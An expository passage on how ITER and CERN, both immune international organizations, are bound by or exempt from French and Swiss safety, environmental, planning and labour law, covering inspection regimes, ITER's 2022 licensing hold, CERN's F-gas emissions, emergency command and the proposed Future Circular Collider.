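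The ITER Organization owns the machine and will operate it. Its members are Euratom (the EU's atomic energy community), China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Like CERN, it has immunity from jurisdiction and inviolable premises. But it holds a French nuclear licence and has to follow French safety law, whereas CERN writes its own radiation rules.

### What Article 14 covers and leaves out

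The EU's Official Journal printed the ITER Agreement, signed in Paris on November 21, 2006, together with the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006* (2006). Article 14 is a single sentence. It requires the organization to observe the host state's applicable laws and regulations in these fields:

- the health and safety of workers and the public
- nuclear safety
- protection against radiation
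- licences and permits
- the handling of nuclear substances
- the environment
- security against deliberate harm, such as sabotage.

Outside those fields, the ITER Organization relies on its own rules. Its Council, on which all the members sit, approved Staff Regulations that govern employment contracts, leave and appeals. Separate rules govern budgets and procurement, and an annex to the treaty covers intellectual property. The headquarters agreement with France adds exemptions from direct taxes, French social security contributions and ordinary immigration formalities. Article 14 doesn't mention personal data either.

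French law and ITER's own rules can both apply to a single job. French law determines what protection an ITER engineer needs when she works near a radiation source, but the Staff Regulations determine her leave and her right to appeal if her contract ends. If she worked for a contractor, French law would normally govern all of these. Laetitia Grammatico-Vidal, then head legal adviser at the French agency for ITER, explained in her 2009 article *The International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor (ITER) International Organisation* that the immunities belong to the organization and certain people and don't create a separate legal territory.

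Article 14 doesn't specify whether it refers to French law as it stood in 2006 or as later amended. The headquarters agreement suggests the latter, because its annex sets out who pays when French law changes the cost of dismantling the site. ITER must build up a decommissioning fund and eventually hand it over to France with the installations. If new French rules on dismantling or radioactive waste raise the cost before the handover, France pays the difference. ITER pays if the increase comes from a change in its design or schedule, or in international standards. This protects the other members from paying more when France tightens its decommissioning rules, but the agreement has no similar clause for construction.

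### How an immune organization can hold a licence

A nuclear operator under a national licence must be able to apply for the licence and be bound by it, and the ITER Agreement provides for both. Article 5 gives the organization the legal capacity to obtain licences, and Article 7 makes its Director-General responsible for safety and for obtaining the permits. Under Article 12(4), the organization's immunities "shall not diminish or affect" its duty to comply with the laws listed in Article 14.

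The agreement also stops the six members other than Euratom from voting to save money by cutting back on compliance. Most Council decisions can go to a weighted vote if consensus fails, but any decision on an Article 14 issue needs the agreement of Euratom, the "Host Party", which holds this veto instead of France.

French courts disregard immunities that have not properly entered French law. France isn't itself a party to the ITER Agreement, and it was doubtful whether Euratom's signature was enough to bring ITER's immunities into French law. France and ITER solved this with a headquarters agreement, which they signed on November 7, 2007. The French parliament approved it the following February, and it took effect on April 9, 2008. France published the text in the Journal officiel's *Décret no 2008-334 du 11 avril 2008* (2008).

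Articles 12(4) and 14 already make French safety law binding, and ITER can comply with a licence without involving a court. Grammatico-Vidal thought that the treaty also needed a clause on waiving immunity to give effect to French law, but the clause seems unnecessary for that purpose. A waiver matters when somebody wants to sue or prosecute the organization. Even then, the Council must decide unanimously that the waiver would not harm the interests of ITER and its members.

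### How inspectors enter inviolable premises

Article 3 of the headquarters agreement declares ITER's buildings, archives and documents inviolable. This would normally bar access without the organization's consent, so the article arranges that consent in advance.

1. The French authorities draw up a framework program of inspections for a set period, in agreement with the Director-General. It fixes a minimum and maximum number of visits, announced and unannounced.
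2. For nuclear safety, the range is 5 to 10 inspections a year. France could propose different numbers after the first year.
3. The Director-General counts as having consented to every inspection under the program. The same goes for extra inspections after the French authorities find an anomaly, and these don't count toward the maximum.
4. Inspectors put their findings in writing, as observations or requests. Where correction is required, ITER has to make it and notify the authorities.

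For any other visit, officials need the Director-General's prior consent. The agreement presumes this consent in a fire or similar emergency. After an anomaly, the presumption lasts until both sides agree that ITER has finished all the prescribed corrections.

ITER can therefore receive a surprise inspection without losing its inviolability, because it consented to such visits when it agreed to the program. Neither the UN in New York nor CERN has agreed to this much. The annex also lets French officials take and test their own samples, so they don't have to rely on ITER's measurements. Treaties for other risky work, including AI development, could use the same kind of advance consent to inspections.

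A separate agreement, the Sénat's *Protocole additionnel, sous forme d’échange de lettres, à l’Accord de siège* (2009), covers labor inspections. Inspectors agree on an annual program of visits with the Director-General and can make extra visits after a particular event. A representative of ITER accompanies them. They can see the safety records that French law requires and question anyone who works on the site, whoever the employer is. Their written observations go to the Director-General and to ITER's internal health and safety committees, so the staff side hears about problems. The protocol's weakness is that either party can end it on six months' notice, which would leave Article 14 in force but remove the detailed arrangements for checking compliance.

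ASNR made five nuclear inspections at ITER in 2025, the minimum under the 2007 agreement. That is more than CERN receives but far fewer than a French nuclear power plant does. The low number is defensible while ITER has no fusion fuel on site, but it would be harder to defend once tritium arrives.

### What France can do if ITER does not comply

The French regulator can't ordinarily use fines to make ITER comply, because Article 4 protects ITER from lawsuits and from the seizure of its property. The only exceptions are a specific waiver, road accidents and traffic offenses, arbitration awards, and deductions from a staff member's salary to pay a court-ordered debt. French law lets the regulator issue formal notices to the operators of licensed nuclear sites, a power that ASNR (2026) delegated to its director general. The regulator could presumably send ITER such a notice, but it couldn't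 collect a penalty unless ITER waived its immunity.

France can, however, intervene if it believes that ITER is breaking the laws covered by Article 14. Under Article 12 of the annex, it first notifies ITER of the corrections it wants. If they find no solution by the deadline, France may "take or impose" (*prendre ou imposer*) interim measures, which in an emergency include ordering ITER to suspend operation of the installations. If the danger is serious and imminent, France need not wait for the deadline.

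This power to suspend operation seems to conflict with Article 4(3), which makes ITER immune from provisional administrative constraint. But the annex is an integral part of the agreement, and Article 16 provides that ITER's privileges don't reduce its duty to obey French safety law. The best reading is that the power is a specific exception to the general immunity. At CERN, by comparison, the host states' security powers expressly include only a right to ask for a suspension.

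Either side can take a dispute to arbitration if negotiation fails to resolve it. Like any licensed operator, ITER can also challenge the regulator's decisions in the French courts, although its immunity blocks most claims against it. For example, an April 2026 decision on the installation stated that the operator had two months to challenge it before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

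People harmed by an accident are in a weaker position. The 1960 Paris Convention, a treaty on nuclear accidents, makes an operator liable without proof of fault and requires it to carry insurance. But its definition of nuclear fuel covers only fissionable material, and in 2005 the secretariat of the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, concluded that the convention did not cover fusion installations. Grammatico-Vidal wrote that ITER would instead owe compensation under ordinary liability rules, through Article 15 of its founding agreement.

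That article says it doesn't waive ITER's immunity. If an accident contaminated a neighbor's vineyard, ITER would have to compensate the owner to the extent it was liable under the relevant law, presumably French, but the owner couldn't sue it in a French court without a waiver. If claims exceeded the budget and insurance, the members would consult on raising more money, which requires a unanimous vote. A licence therefore protects the public mainly by preventing accidents and does much less to help people afterward.

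### From the application to the 2022 refusal

ITER applied for permission to create the nuclear installation on January 31, 2008, in a letter with the treaty attached (ITER Organization 2008). Under French rules, it became a nuclear operator on the day it applied. Construction began on the site in 2010, and France authorized the installation by decree on November 9, 2012.

The decree approved a design, but ITER still had to prove at later stages that it was building the machine safely. On November 12, 2013, the regulator, then called ASN, set a series of requirements. One of them, numbered 174-07, was a hold point that required ITER to get ASN's agreement before it started assembling the tokamak's equipment inside the cryostat, the insulated chamber around the machine.

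The concrete slab under the tokamak was already a concern in 2014, when ASN allowed ITER to pour it but asked for a separate file on its strength. ASN wanted to check the final weight of the equipment before ITER installed any of it.

ITER asked for release of the hold point on February 1, 2021, according to ASN (2022), whose letter of January 25, 2022, refused it. (The regulator's annual report for 2021 gives March 2020 as the date of the request.) The letter gave these reasons:

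- **Neutrons.** ITER expected more neutrons over the machine's lifetime than the maximum on which the design was based.
- **Radiation maps.** Calculations of the dose in each room did not properly account for materials becoming more radioactive over time. ITER also had to use more cautious assumptions for workers in rooms next to the nuclear buildings.
- **Shielding.** The design of the shields was unfinished, although their weight affects the tokamak's supports.
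- **Accidents.** ITER had reported large uncertainties about how much radioactive material could escape inside the plant during an accident. This could affect dust control, ventilation and the systems that remove tritium from air.
- **The building.** The structural model did not include recent changes in weight or known defects, such as places where the slab had come away from its earthquake bearings. It also left out an extreme earthquake and some combinations of heat and pressure.
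- **The vacuum vessel.** The first two sectors delivered to the site had the wrong dimensions, so ITER could not be sure that its methods for welding and checking them would work.

Several of these problems involve weight. If radiation in a corridor is too high, ITER may need thicker shielding, which adds weight that the slab has to support in an earthquake. The regulator wanted answers before workers welded the vessel together because changing the shielding or the slab becomes much harder afterward.

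In a letter, ASN told ITER not to do anything to the misshapen sectors that would be hard to reverse. It recommended a thorough design review with outside experts before ITER applied again. A month later, *The next step in ITER licensing* (Perrier, 2022) described the letter as a request for "some further clarifications" in a customary process. Gilles Perrier, head of ITER's safety department, said staff aimed to provide key answers in the second quarter of 2022. The Director-General still hoped for release without delaying assembly.

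That was far too optimistic. ASN said in its 2021 report that the vessel's design was not far enough along, and it was also waiting for a revised project schedule that took the pandemic into account. In its annual report for 2022, it was still asking for a new file with a final design and complete demonstrations.

### Repairs and a new plan

ITER also had a problem unrelated to its licence. In November 2021, helium tests found a leak in the thermal shield, a layer of cooled panels between the vacuum vessel and the very cold magnets. About 23 kilometers of cooling pipe ran across the panels. Bending and welding had left stress in the pipes, and chlorine residues had slowly corroded the metal. The cracks were up to 2.2 millimeters deep, according to World Nuclear News' *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak*.

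ITER made the defects public only in late November 2022, a year after the first leak. By January 2023 its staff were taking apart some of what they had assembled. Nuclear News' *ITER leaders outline plan for component repairs and replacements* (2023) reported that they planned to replace the pipes and repair the vessel sectors. The new Director-General, Pietro Barabaschi, said there was no scandal.

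In June 2024 ITER announced a new plan to start research operation in 2035, with a first phase that includes deuterium-deuterium fusion. First plasma was originally due in 2018, and in 2016 the Council moved it to 2025. The gap between these dates and 2035 somewhat overstates the delay, because the 2035 start is more ambitious than the brief first plasma in the older schedules.

The plan also changes how ITER intends to prove its safety. ITER had trouble making a conclusive case for the machine's whole lifetime, so it proposed to make the case in stages, using what it learns in each phase of operation to justify the next. This is reasonable for a machine with no predecessor of its size, but it means ITER would build and start the machine before completing the safety case for its most radioactive phase. The regulator has to decide whether an early stage could commit ITER to a design that later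 proves inadequate.

In its report on 2025, ASNR said that the repairs were continuing and that the hold point remained in force. ITER planned to apply in 2026 for changes to the 2013 requirements and for permission to assemble the vessel. ASNR also criticized ITER's management, saying that the organization had not finished reorganizing its safety supervision, needed to improve its handling of departures from specifications, and was not paying enough attention to the combined effect of its many technical changes.

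Even minor matters go through the French system. ITER sought a permit to take in water and discharge non-radioactive effluent during construction, and the review led it to apply for a larger official site boundary on August 1, 2025. The government referred a draft decree to the regulator, ASNR, in December, and ASNR issued its *Avis no 2026-AV-021* (2026) in February.

The hold in practice prevents ITER from welding the sectors of the machine together, so it has meanwhile been lowering them into the assembly pit. It had installed six of the nine by July 28, 2026, almost six months ahead of schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). The seventh followed on November 25 and 26. Luo (2026) reported for the Xinhua news agency, in *全球最大“人造太阳”建造又有新进展*, that ITER expects to place the last two by the second quarter of 2027 and then start welding. Without the regulator's approval,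 work would stop at that point.

### How much of the delay came from regulation

The refusal and the defective parts overlapped, so the years since 2022 can't all go into one column.

| Problem | Cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cracked pipes on the thermal shield | Defective parts | ITER had to undo assembly work and replace the pipes |
| Vessel sectors with the wrong dimensions | Defective parts, which also became a ground for ASN's refusal | Repairs continued in 2025 |
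| Unfinished shielding, radiation maps and structural model | Incomplete design, which the licensing review brought to a head | ITER needed a new safety file |
| Pressure-equipment rules for the vessel | Regulation | Requirements modeled on fission reactors applied until April 2026 |

ITER could not have assembled the machine on its old schedule even if ASN had approved it in 2022, because the pipes were cracked and the sectors needed repair. Perrier said in February 2022 that the regulator's action had not yet affected the assembly schedule. Under the current sequence, ITER welds only after all nine sectors are in place, so the hold has not yet been the only obstacle to welding. ITER may have chosen that sequence partly because of the hold, since it allows lifting to continue while the safety file is unfinished.

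The refusal may also have saved time. If ITER had welded the first sectors in 2022, reaching the cracked pipes and correcting the dimensions would have been much harder. Nobody can measure that benefit precisely, but any assessment of the licence's burden on the project should include it.

ITER was already seven years behind schedule by 2016, well before it asked for permission to assemble the vessel, so the hold point did not cause that delay. Licensing might have contributed to it.

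ITER's costs are even harder to divide between repairs, redesign and regulation. The EU's Court of Auditors put Europe's share at €25.8 billion in October 2025, €4.2 billion above the earlier estimate, according to *Brussels bets on fusion power* (Feore, 2026). Europe pays almost half of the construction costs. The increase covers only one member and isn't broken down by cause, so it doesn't show how much complying with French law costs.

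### Rules written for fission reactors

The vacuum vessel gives ITER's critics a good example of French law fitting fusion badly. Early in the project, it was legally classed as nuclear pressure equipment, along with components of ordinary fission reactors. In a typical fission reactor, hot water pushes hard against the walls, so pressure largely determines how strong they must be. Water also circulates inside the double wall of ITER's vessel, but the magnets and the electric current in the plasma exert much greater forces on the vessel than the water does.

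The category affected how ITER had to manufacture and check the vessel, including how large a weld flaw it could accept. Barabaschi made changing the category a priority after he took office in 2022. Nuclear News' *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation* (2026) used the case to warn that fusion machines could get "pigeonholed" into rules designed for fission.

ITER submitted a request to the French environment ministry on March 5, 2025. The ministry passed it to the nuclear regulator, ASNR, in June. The regulator's experts gave their opinion in December, and the public had two weeks to comment the following spring. On April 14, 2026, 13 months after the request, ASNR accepted in *Décision nº 2026-DC-042* (2026) that the vessel was outside the pressure-equipment rules.

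The regulator did not give ITER special treatment as an international organization. French law already had an exclusion for equipment in which pressure is not a significant design factor, and ASNR agreed that it applied. It also attached conditions:

- ITER must specify the safety requirements for each part of the vessel within 12 months, based on recognized technical codes.
- An approved outside body must check manufacturing, installation and repairs.
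- ITER must set a limit for flaws in the welds between sectors that prevents a sudden rupture.
- At least a year before the first experiments, it must submit a plan for monitoring the vessel in operation, including parts that inspectors can't easily reach.

The vessel, as the first barrier against a release, is also still subject to nuclear safety law. The ITER Organization welcomed the decision and said it was preparing new technical criteria (*Key ruling on ITER vessel strengthens fit-for-purpose fusion regulatory approach*, 2026).

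The criticism was right about the vessel, and the regulator accepted it, but it doesn't explain the 2022 refusal. Most of ASN's objections at the time concerned neutron exposure, radioactive dust, shielding and the strength of a building, which matter in a fusion plant regardless of the rules for fission.

Some argue more broadly that fusion shouldn't be under nuclear licensing at all. Britain regulates fusion machines like other non-nuclear uses of radioactive material, which an official of its Environment Agency called proportionate to the hazards. Two older fusion machines, JET in England and Tore Supra in France, came under industrial environmental law. Grammatico-Vidal suggested that this was because national categories differ or because some machines contain too little radioactivity to reach the threshold for a nuclear site. ITER will hold large quantities of tritium, so comparing it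 with small experiments is less persuasive.

Zhang and Zhu (2026) reported in *欧盟发布首份核聚变能源战略* that the European Commission published its first fusion strategy on December 2, 2026, and plans to propose a regulatory framework with safety requirements by 2030. If the framework leads to changes in French law, Article 14 would apply them to ITER without a treaty amendment. CERN could have proposed its own equivalent rule at any time, whereas ITER has to wait for French law to change or, as with the vessel, find an exception already in it.

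### The IAEA's own laboratories at Seibersdorf

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which writes international nuclear safety standards, has laboratories at Seibersdorf, southeast of Vienna. Some of them analyze uranium and plutonium samples that its inspectors collect at nuclear sites. The IAEA's founding statute left the agency's immunities to separate agreements, such as the *Accord sur les privilèges et immunités de l’Agence internationale de l’énergie atomique* (1959). The statute also directs the agency to apply its safety standards to its own operations. An internal regulator therefore appears to be mainly responsible for radiation safety at Seibersdorf.

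Early on August 3, 2008, pressure built up in a small sealed sample bottle in a safe, and plutonium contaminated the storage room. Nobody was working in the laboratory. The IAEA announced the same day that it saw no sign of a release to the environment. It said it would investigate and would restrict access to the affected rooms until they were clean. It also informed the Austrian regulator.

In that account, Austria received a report, while the agency ran both the laboratory and the investigation. A similar accident at ITER would also lead to a report, which the headquarters agreement requires without delay. But once the French authorities had established that there was a problem, their inspectors could enter with the Director-General's presumed consent until both sides agreed that ITER had fixed it.

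## Environmental, building and emergency rules at CERN

CERN's 2010 agreement with France and Switzerland covers only radiation and the safety of installations that produce it. It doesn't cover the oil in CERN's transformers, the noise from its cooling equipment, the water it discharges into local streams or the powerful greenhouse gases that leak from its detectors. At ITER, French environmental law would govern all of these. CERN mostly writes its own rules on them, and it doesn't have to submit those rules for formal approval.

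### CERN's rules and the gaps between them

CERN's Safety Policy covers health and safety at work, the environment and the safe operation of CERN's machines. CERN makes safety rules for its whole site, taking French, Swiss and EU law into account. Under the policy, each rule is "deemed to fully cover the matter concerned". Where CERN has no rule, French law applies on the French side of the border and Swiss law on the Swiss side.

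Suppose CERN had a rule on storing solvents but none on felling trees. The solvent rule would fully replace French and Swiss law on solvent storage across the site, while felling a tree would come under the law of the country where it stood. If French law required a drip tray under each solvent drum and the CERN rule didn't mention trays, CERN's position would be that no tray was required, because its rule already covered solvent storage.

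CERN has described this fallback in different ways. According to an older page, *A strategy for the environment*, CERN adopts "the most relevant regulation of the two Host States", which would let it choose between them. *The CERN Safety Policy and Organization in matters of Safety* (Goehring-Crinon, 2017), a set of slides from CERN's safety unit, describes national procedures as not directly applicable, although CERN respects the host states' standards in practice. The current policy and CERN's *Environment Report 2023–2024* both give the territorial version, so that is the one to rely on. But this is CERN's own policy, and CERN could presumably change it without asking either government.

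Since 2006 CERN has issued its binding rules as Safety Regulations, General Safety Instructions and Special Safety Instructions. Older Safety Codes stay in force until they are revised, according to the CERN page that introduces the rules.

Many of these rules incorporate European law by reference. CERN's *Launch Safety Agreement*, an older template for new experiments, requires pressure vessels to meet the essential requirements of the EU's pressure-equipment directive, and nuclear pressure equipment to comply with a French ministerial order of December 2005. Similar rules applied to ITER's vacuum vessel until the French regulator agreed in 2026 that they were unsuitable for it. At CERN, the technical standard may be the same as in a French factory, but HSE, a safety unit within the organization that builds the equipment, applies the French order, supervises the pressure test and clears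 the equipment for use.

The HSE unit reports directly to the Director-General, and on her or his behalf it grants safety clearance for any project with major safety implications. Three other bodies deal with the environment:

| Body | Founded | Members | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripartite committee for the environment (CTE) | 2007 | CERN, the canton of Geneva and French local state authorities | Discusses non-radiological matters at two plenary meetings a year and regular technical ones |
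| Energy Management Panel | 2015 (2011 in an older CERN account) | CERN's main energy users | Looks for ways to save and reuse energy |
| CERN Environmental Protection Steering board (CEPS) | 2017 | CERN's departments, with a chair from the HSE unit | Proposes environmental targets and follows them up |

Targets take effect when the Enlarged Directorate, made up of CERN's directors and department heads, approves them. Only the CTE, which is based on a memorandum of cooperation, includes outsiders. CERN describes the CTE's work as meetings and coordination, and doesn't mention any power to approve rules, inspect buildings or order changes. The radiation authorities have much more power because they can withhold homologation and take disputes to arbitration.

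### From a leaking detector to a public report

Guida (2024), in *Emissions*, attributes about 78 percent of CERN's direct greenhouse-gas emissions to fluorinated gases, or F-gases, which trap far more heat per tonne than carbon dioxide. CERN uses them in cooling systems and in some detectors, where they help to record passing particles. The experiments produce about 90 percent of CERN's direct emissions.

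In particle detection, gas escapes mainly through leaks in the pipes that supply the detectors. The parts are packed so tightly that technicians have trouble locating the leaks. According to *Emissions*, a chapter of CERN's environment report, CERN calculates its emissions by multiplying the amount of each gas it actually consumed by the gas's global warming potential, which compares the warming from a tonne of that gas with that from a tonne of CO2. On the 2007 scale that CERN uses, HFC-134a, a common refrigerant, has a potential of 1,430. If a detector loses 100 kilograms of it in a year, CERN adds 143 tonnes of CO2 equivalent (tCO2e) to its total.

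This method is sensible because gas that technicians have to replace has most likely leaked into the air, but it depends on CERN's own gas records. CERN publishes the results in a report every two years and released the latest on November 13, 2025 (CERN, 2025).

| | Direct emissions in tCO2e |
|---|---|
| 2018, the baseline year (calculated from the target) | about 192,000 |
| 2022 | 184,173 |
| 2023 | 170,482 |
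| 2024 | 170,024 |
| Target for the end of Run 3 (28 percent below 2018) | 138,300 |
| Target for 2030 (50 percent below 2018) | about 96,000 |

In 2024 CERN's emissions were about 11 percent below the baseline, and it needed to cut almost 32,000 tonnes more. Total emissions hardly changed between 2023 and 2024, though some reductions were under way. The ATLAS experiment replaced 30 percent of the HFC-134a in one type of detector with CO2 and began injecting resin into gas inlets to stop new leaks. At the CMS experiment, a plant that recovers HFC-134a with 80 percent efficiency has been fully operational since 2024.

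The deadline depends on the accelerator schedule. Run 3, the LHC's third period of operation, was due to end in 2025, but CERN later extended it to mid-2026. The LHC is now shut until 2030 (Ruher, 2026, *Le LHC s'éteint pour 4 ans*). In May 2025, Cook told colleagues that there was "no showstopper" to meeting the target by the first year of the shutdown (Cook, 2025, *Zooming in on the CERN Environment report*). The target would be easier to meet then than during a full year of collisions, because detectors should need less gas when no beam is running. In August 2026, the latest figure on CERN's website was still for 2024. If CERN keeps publishing every two years, the result will be public in late 2027.

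The target also leaves out about half of CERN's footprint. In 2024, electricity accounted for another 66,965 tonnes, purchases for 102,730 tonnes, and travel, commuting, catering, waste and water treatment together for 11,553 tonnes.

CERN's immunity protects it from coercive measures by national authorities, so no national regulator can compel it to meet the target. The F-gas policy it adopted in 2024 nevertheless follows the principles of the EU's F-gas regulation. The CERN Council could presumably order the management to cut emissions, and most of its decisions need only a simple majority. France and Switzerland together had two of the Council's 24 votes at the end of 2024, so they could raise the subject but would need other members' support to pass a decision. At ITER, by contrast, Euratom has a veto over decisions that concern environmental law.

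CERN's management also has less control over the experiments that emit the gas than over its own buildings. The experiments are collaborations of universities and institutes with their own finances and organization, each linked to CERN by a memorandum of understanding. They have to follow CERN's safety rules on its site. But a new gas mixture has to work in a detector that hundreds of physicists rely on, and those physicists will want years of tests before they accept it.

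### Who commands in an emergency

National officials can't enter CERN to check its chemical stores or cooling towers without the Director-General's approval. Firefighters can enter without it in some cases, under a treaty that CERN, France and Switzerland signed on December 8, 2016. The treaty took effect on August 15, 2017. Before that, CERN had separate arrangements with the authorities in Geneva and with the French département of Ain. The three parties wanted a firmer legal framework and better coordination, according to CERN's *Reinforcing cooperation between the emergency services* (2016).

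Suppose a transformer catches fire at one of CERN's sites in France:

1. **CERN responds.** It has its own fire and rescue service, which commands the operation by default. CERN judges how serious the fire is and may call for French help. It must then consult the French crews on methods and take account of their views.
2. **French crews may come uncalled.** They can do this if a serious accident or fire requires immediate action and endangers people or the safety of either country. The treaty treats the Director-General's consent as already given, and the French have to inform CERN without delay.
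3. **France may take command.** It can do so if it considers its own security at risk, if CERN declares that it can't lead the operation, or for any other reason that it gives CERN. CERN's crew then becomes the reinforcement and supplies its expertise. The French commander has to consult CERN, especially about possible damage to its installations.

The host state can take command whenever it chooses, because the treaty doesn't limit the "other reason" it may give. This open wording makes sense in an emergency, when nobody should be arguing about who is in charge. But if a rescuer damages a neighbor's property, the party in command pays the compensation, except in cases of intent or gross negligence. France might therefore hesitate to take command at a fire among equipment that its crews don't know.

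If the emergency threatens both countries, they consult each other on who should lead. An older convention between them also lets each country's authorities act on the other's part of the site, so a Geneva crew can work on the French side. An operational document that isn't legally binding sets out the practical details, including joint exercises and advance visits that help crews find their way around about 800 buildings and many kilometers of tunnel.

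The treaty works well for rescue but doesn't replace inspection. A Geneva fire officer who notices blocked exits during an exercise can mention them to CERN, but the treaty doesn't let him come back a month later to check that they have been cleared.

### Building permits and the Future Circular Collider

CERN applies for national construction permits. For any significant new project, it sends the local authorities a noise assessment with the permit application. This fits its fallback rule that national law applies where CERN has no rules of its own, assuming it has made none on planning. Applying also makes practical sense because new buildings affect roads, farmland and neighbors outside its site, where CERN's safety rules have no force.

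The largest test is the proposed Future Circular Collider (FCC). Its tunnel would run 100 to 400 meters underground, beneath Lake Geneva, the canton of Geneva and the French départements of Ain and Haute-Savoie. Five of its eight surface access sites would be in Haute-Savoie. *Projet FCC* (Galand, 2026) puts the price at €16 billion. The project was the favored option in the 2026 update of the European strategy for particle physics, but its funding wasn't settled as of May 2026, according to *Can CERN’s $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* (Feresin, 2026).

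Switzerland changed its law partly with this project in mind. Under the old system, Geneva was responsible for a procedure that took about eight years before CERN could build on its Swiss land, according to The Swiss Times' *Parliament says yes to planning basis for nuclear research center*. In December 2021, the Federal Council, the Swiss government, decided to draw up a federal plan for all CERN projects. Under that proposal, federal authorities would also issue CERN's building permits, according to slides by the Swiss research secretariat, SERI (2022). They would weigh the need for land against environmental, research and foreign policy.

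This required an amendment to the federal research act. The National Council, the lower house, approved it in May 2024 by 116 votes to 59. The Swiss Times' *First yes to planning basis for Cern nuclear research center* (2024) reported that the right-wing Swiss People's Party opposed it, fearing it would set a precedent. The upper house voted 32 to 0 in favor, and parliament adopted the final text on September 27, 2024. CERN's *Switzerland* welcomed the vote as an "important milestone" while the plan itself was still in preparation.

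The change moves the decision from the canton to the federal government, which also conducts Switzerland's relations with CERN as a host state. CERN remains subject to Swiss planning law. The federal government must still consult Geneva on the plan, which the Federal Office for Spatial Development described as partly a response to a request from the canton.

**France** has held the public debate that comes early in its procedure. CERN and RTE, the company that runs the French electricity grid, jointly referred the project and its power connection to the National Commission for Public Debate, the state body that organizes such debates. The debate ran from June 2 to October 1, 2026, alongside a separate consultation in Switzerland, according to *Projet FCC du CERN* (Boudoul, Vacavant and Sarazin, 2026). More than 2,400 people took part in the meetings. The commission was due to give its assessment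 on December 3, and CERN has to respond to it, according to *Haute-Savoie : fin du débat public sur le futur collisionneur du CERN* (Terra, 2026).

The commission can't reject the project, because its job is to report what people argued. The legally decisive step on the French side comes later. Before digging starts, French law ordinarily requires an environmental authorization from the prefect, the central government's representative in a département, after an impact study and further public consultation. It would be a weak argument that CERN's status exempts it because national procedures don't apply to it directly. CERN's own policy refers to French law where CERN has no rule, and RTE, an ordinary French company, needs French permits for its power line in any case.

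As of early December 2026, the FCC is still a proposal. It does not have the French authorization or the Swiss approval it would need, and the CERN Council has not yet decided whether to build it.

### What neighbors can challenge

People who live near CERN can complain to it about noise from its equipment, such as a humming transformer. An engineer inspects the site, finds the source and designs a remedy, and CERN then measures the noise again. CERN received four such complaints in 2023 and 2024. It dealt with three by stacking concrete blocks of the kind it uses for radiation shielding. The fourth, about cooling equipment, has to wait for the long shutdown.

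CERN measures noise at 70 places each year and reports the results to the local authorities and the CTE. Its noise policy, agreed with the host states, limits noise at the edge of its sites to 3 decibels above the 2018 level. Neighbors seem to get a competent service, but those who are dissatisfied can't sue CERN in a French or Swiss court unless it waives its immunity. They can ask their mayor or the canton to raise the matter with CERN. This may well help, but neither can impose a remedy.

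CERN also set its own goal for reducing water pollution. It aims to discharge 90 percent less zinc into the Nant d'Avril, a Swiss river, by 2030. A canton could order an ordinary factory to make such a cut by a certain date. In its environment report, CERN states that no event in 2023–2024 "would have led to a fine or a non-monetary sanction". CERN made this judgment itself, and the wording is conditional because no authority could have fined it.

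New construction is much easier for opponents to challenge, because the state has to approve it. A French authorization is an act of the French government, so a neighbor or an environmental association can ask an administrative court to annul it. The defendant would be the state, so CERN's immunity wouldn't block the case. In Switzerland, opponents can normally appeal federal planning approvals to the Federal Administrative Court, and established environmental organizations have their own right of appeal against large projects. A ruling against the permit might not bind CERN directly, but it would stop RTE and could stop the contractors, both of which CERN needs to build a 91-kilometer tunnel.

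An environmental group could delay the FCC for years over its effect on a wetland, but it cannot go to court over the 170,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent that CERN's existing facilities emit each year.

CERN responds to its critics mainly by reporting openly and setting targets. Fabiola Gianotti, then its Director-General, promised in the environment report that a future flagship machine would be "a model for environmentally aware, sustainable research". The reports support this to some extent, since they include unfavorable figures as well as favorable ones. The Swiss government responds that its federal plan will balance research against other interests and give everyone more certainty.

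Some people near the route are not satisfied with these answers. In September 2026, 80 French and Swiss elected officials called for more transparency about the collider because they feared its environmental impact (Terra, *Haute Savoie : 80 élus exigent plus de transparence sur le méga-collisionneur*, 2026). The following month, campaigners were promoting an initiative to give the people of Geneva a say (Swissinfo, *Geneva campaigners demand local say on Future Circular Collider*, 2026). The new Swiss law makes that harder. If the federal government issues the permit, a vote in Geneva could bind the canton in its dealings with Bern, but it might not stop the tunnel.

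## Employment law for staff and contractors

Two electricians who work side by side at CERN can come under different employment law. If CERN employs one of them, its staff rules govern her pay, leave and dismissal, and she can't sue CERN in a French or Swiss labor court. If the other works for a CERN contractor, his employer has no immunity, and national labor law protects him much as it would on any other site.

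Many international organizations divide their workforce into staff and contractors' employees. Staff take disputes with the organization to an administrative tribunal, an international court for such cases, instead of to the local courts. Contractors' employees keep their rights under national law, but they may work in buildings that national inspectors can't enter.

### From an internal appeal to the tribunal

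The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labor standards, hosts a tribunal that began in 1927 as the League of Nations' tribunal. The ILO (2015) told its governing body that its officials need an independent tribunal because the organization's immunity prevents them from bringing labor disputes in national courts. Other organizations can also accept the tribunal's jurisdiction. In March 2018, 60 organizations were using it (ILO, 2018), including CERN and the European Patent Organisation, whose patent office is in Munich and has a branch in Rijswijk, near The Hague.

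Suppose the patent office refuses an examiner a promotion. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2017) described the internal stages of such a dispute, and the ILO's *Statute of the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization* governs the rest:

1. The examiner objects to the President of the office.
2. If the President rejects the objection, it goes to an Internal Appeals Committee, which gives the President its advice.
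3. The President makes the final decision.
4. The examiner has 90 days from notice of that decision to file a complaint with the tribunal. If management makes no decision on a claim within 60 days, she can go to the tribunal anyway, and the 90 days run from then.
5. Three of the tribunal's seven judges normally decide the case, with or without a hearing. If she wins, they cancel the decision or order the office to do what it owed her. Where that is impossible or inadvisable, they award compensation, which the office pays.

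The judges must all have different nationalities, and each must have held their country's highest judicial office or be qualified for it. Nobody can appeal the tribunal's judgments, although the tribunal can review or interpret them.

Filing a complaint doesn't suspend the decision, so a dismissed examiner stays dismissed while the case runs. The tribunal is open only to current and former officials and to people who derive rights from them, such as heirs. A union can't bring a claim of its own. Union Syndicale's *ILO Tribunal*, a critique from a federation of staff unions, adds that the judges have been inconsistent about whether human rights count as a source of law.

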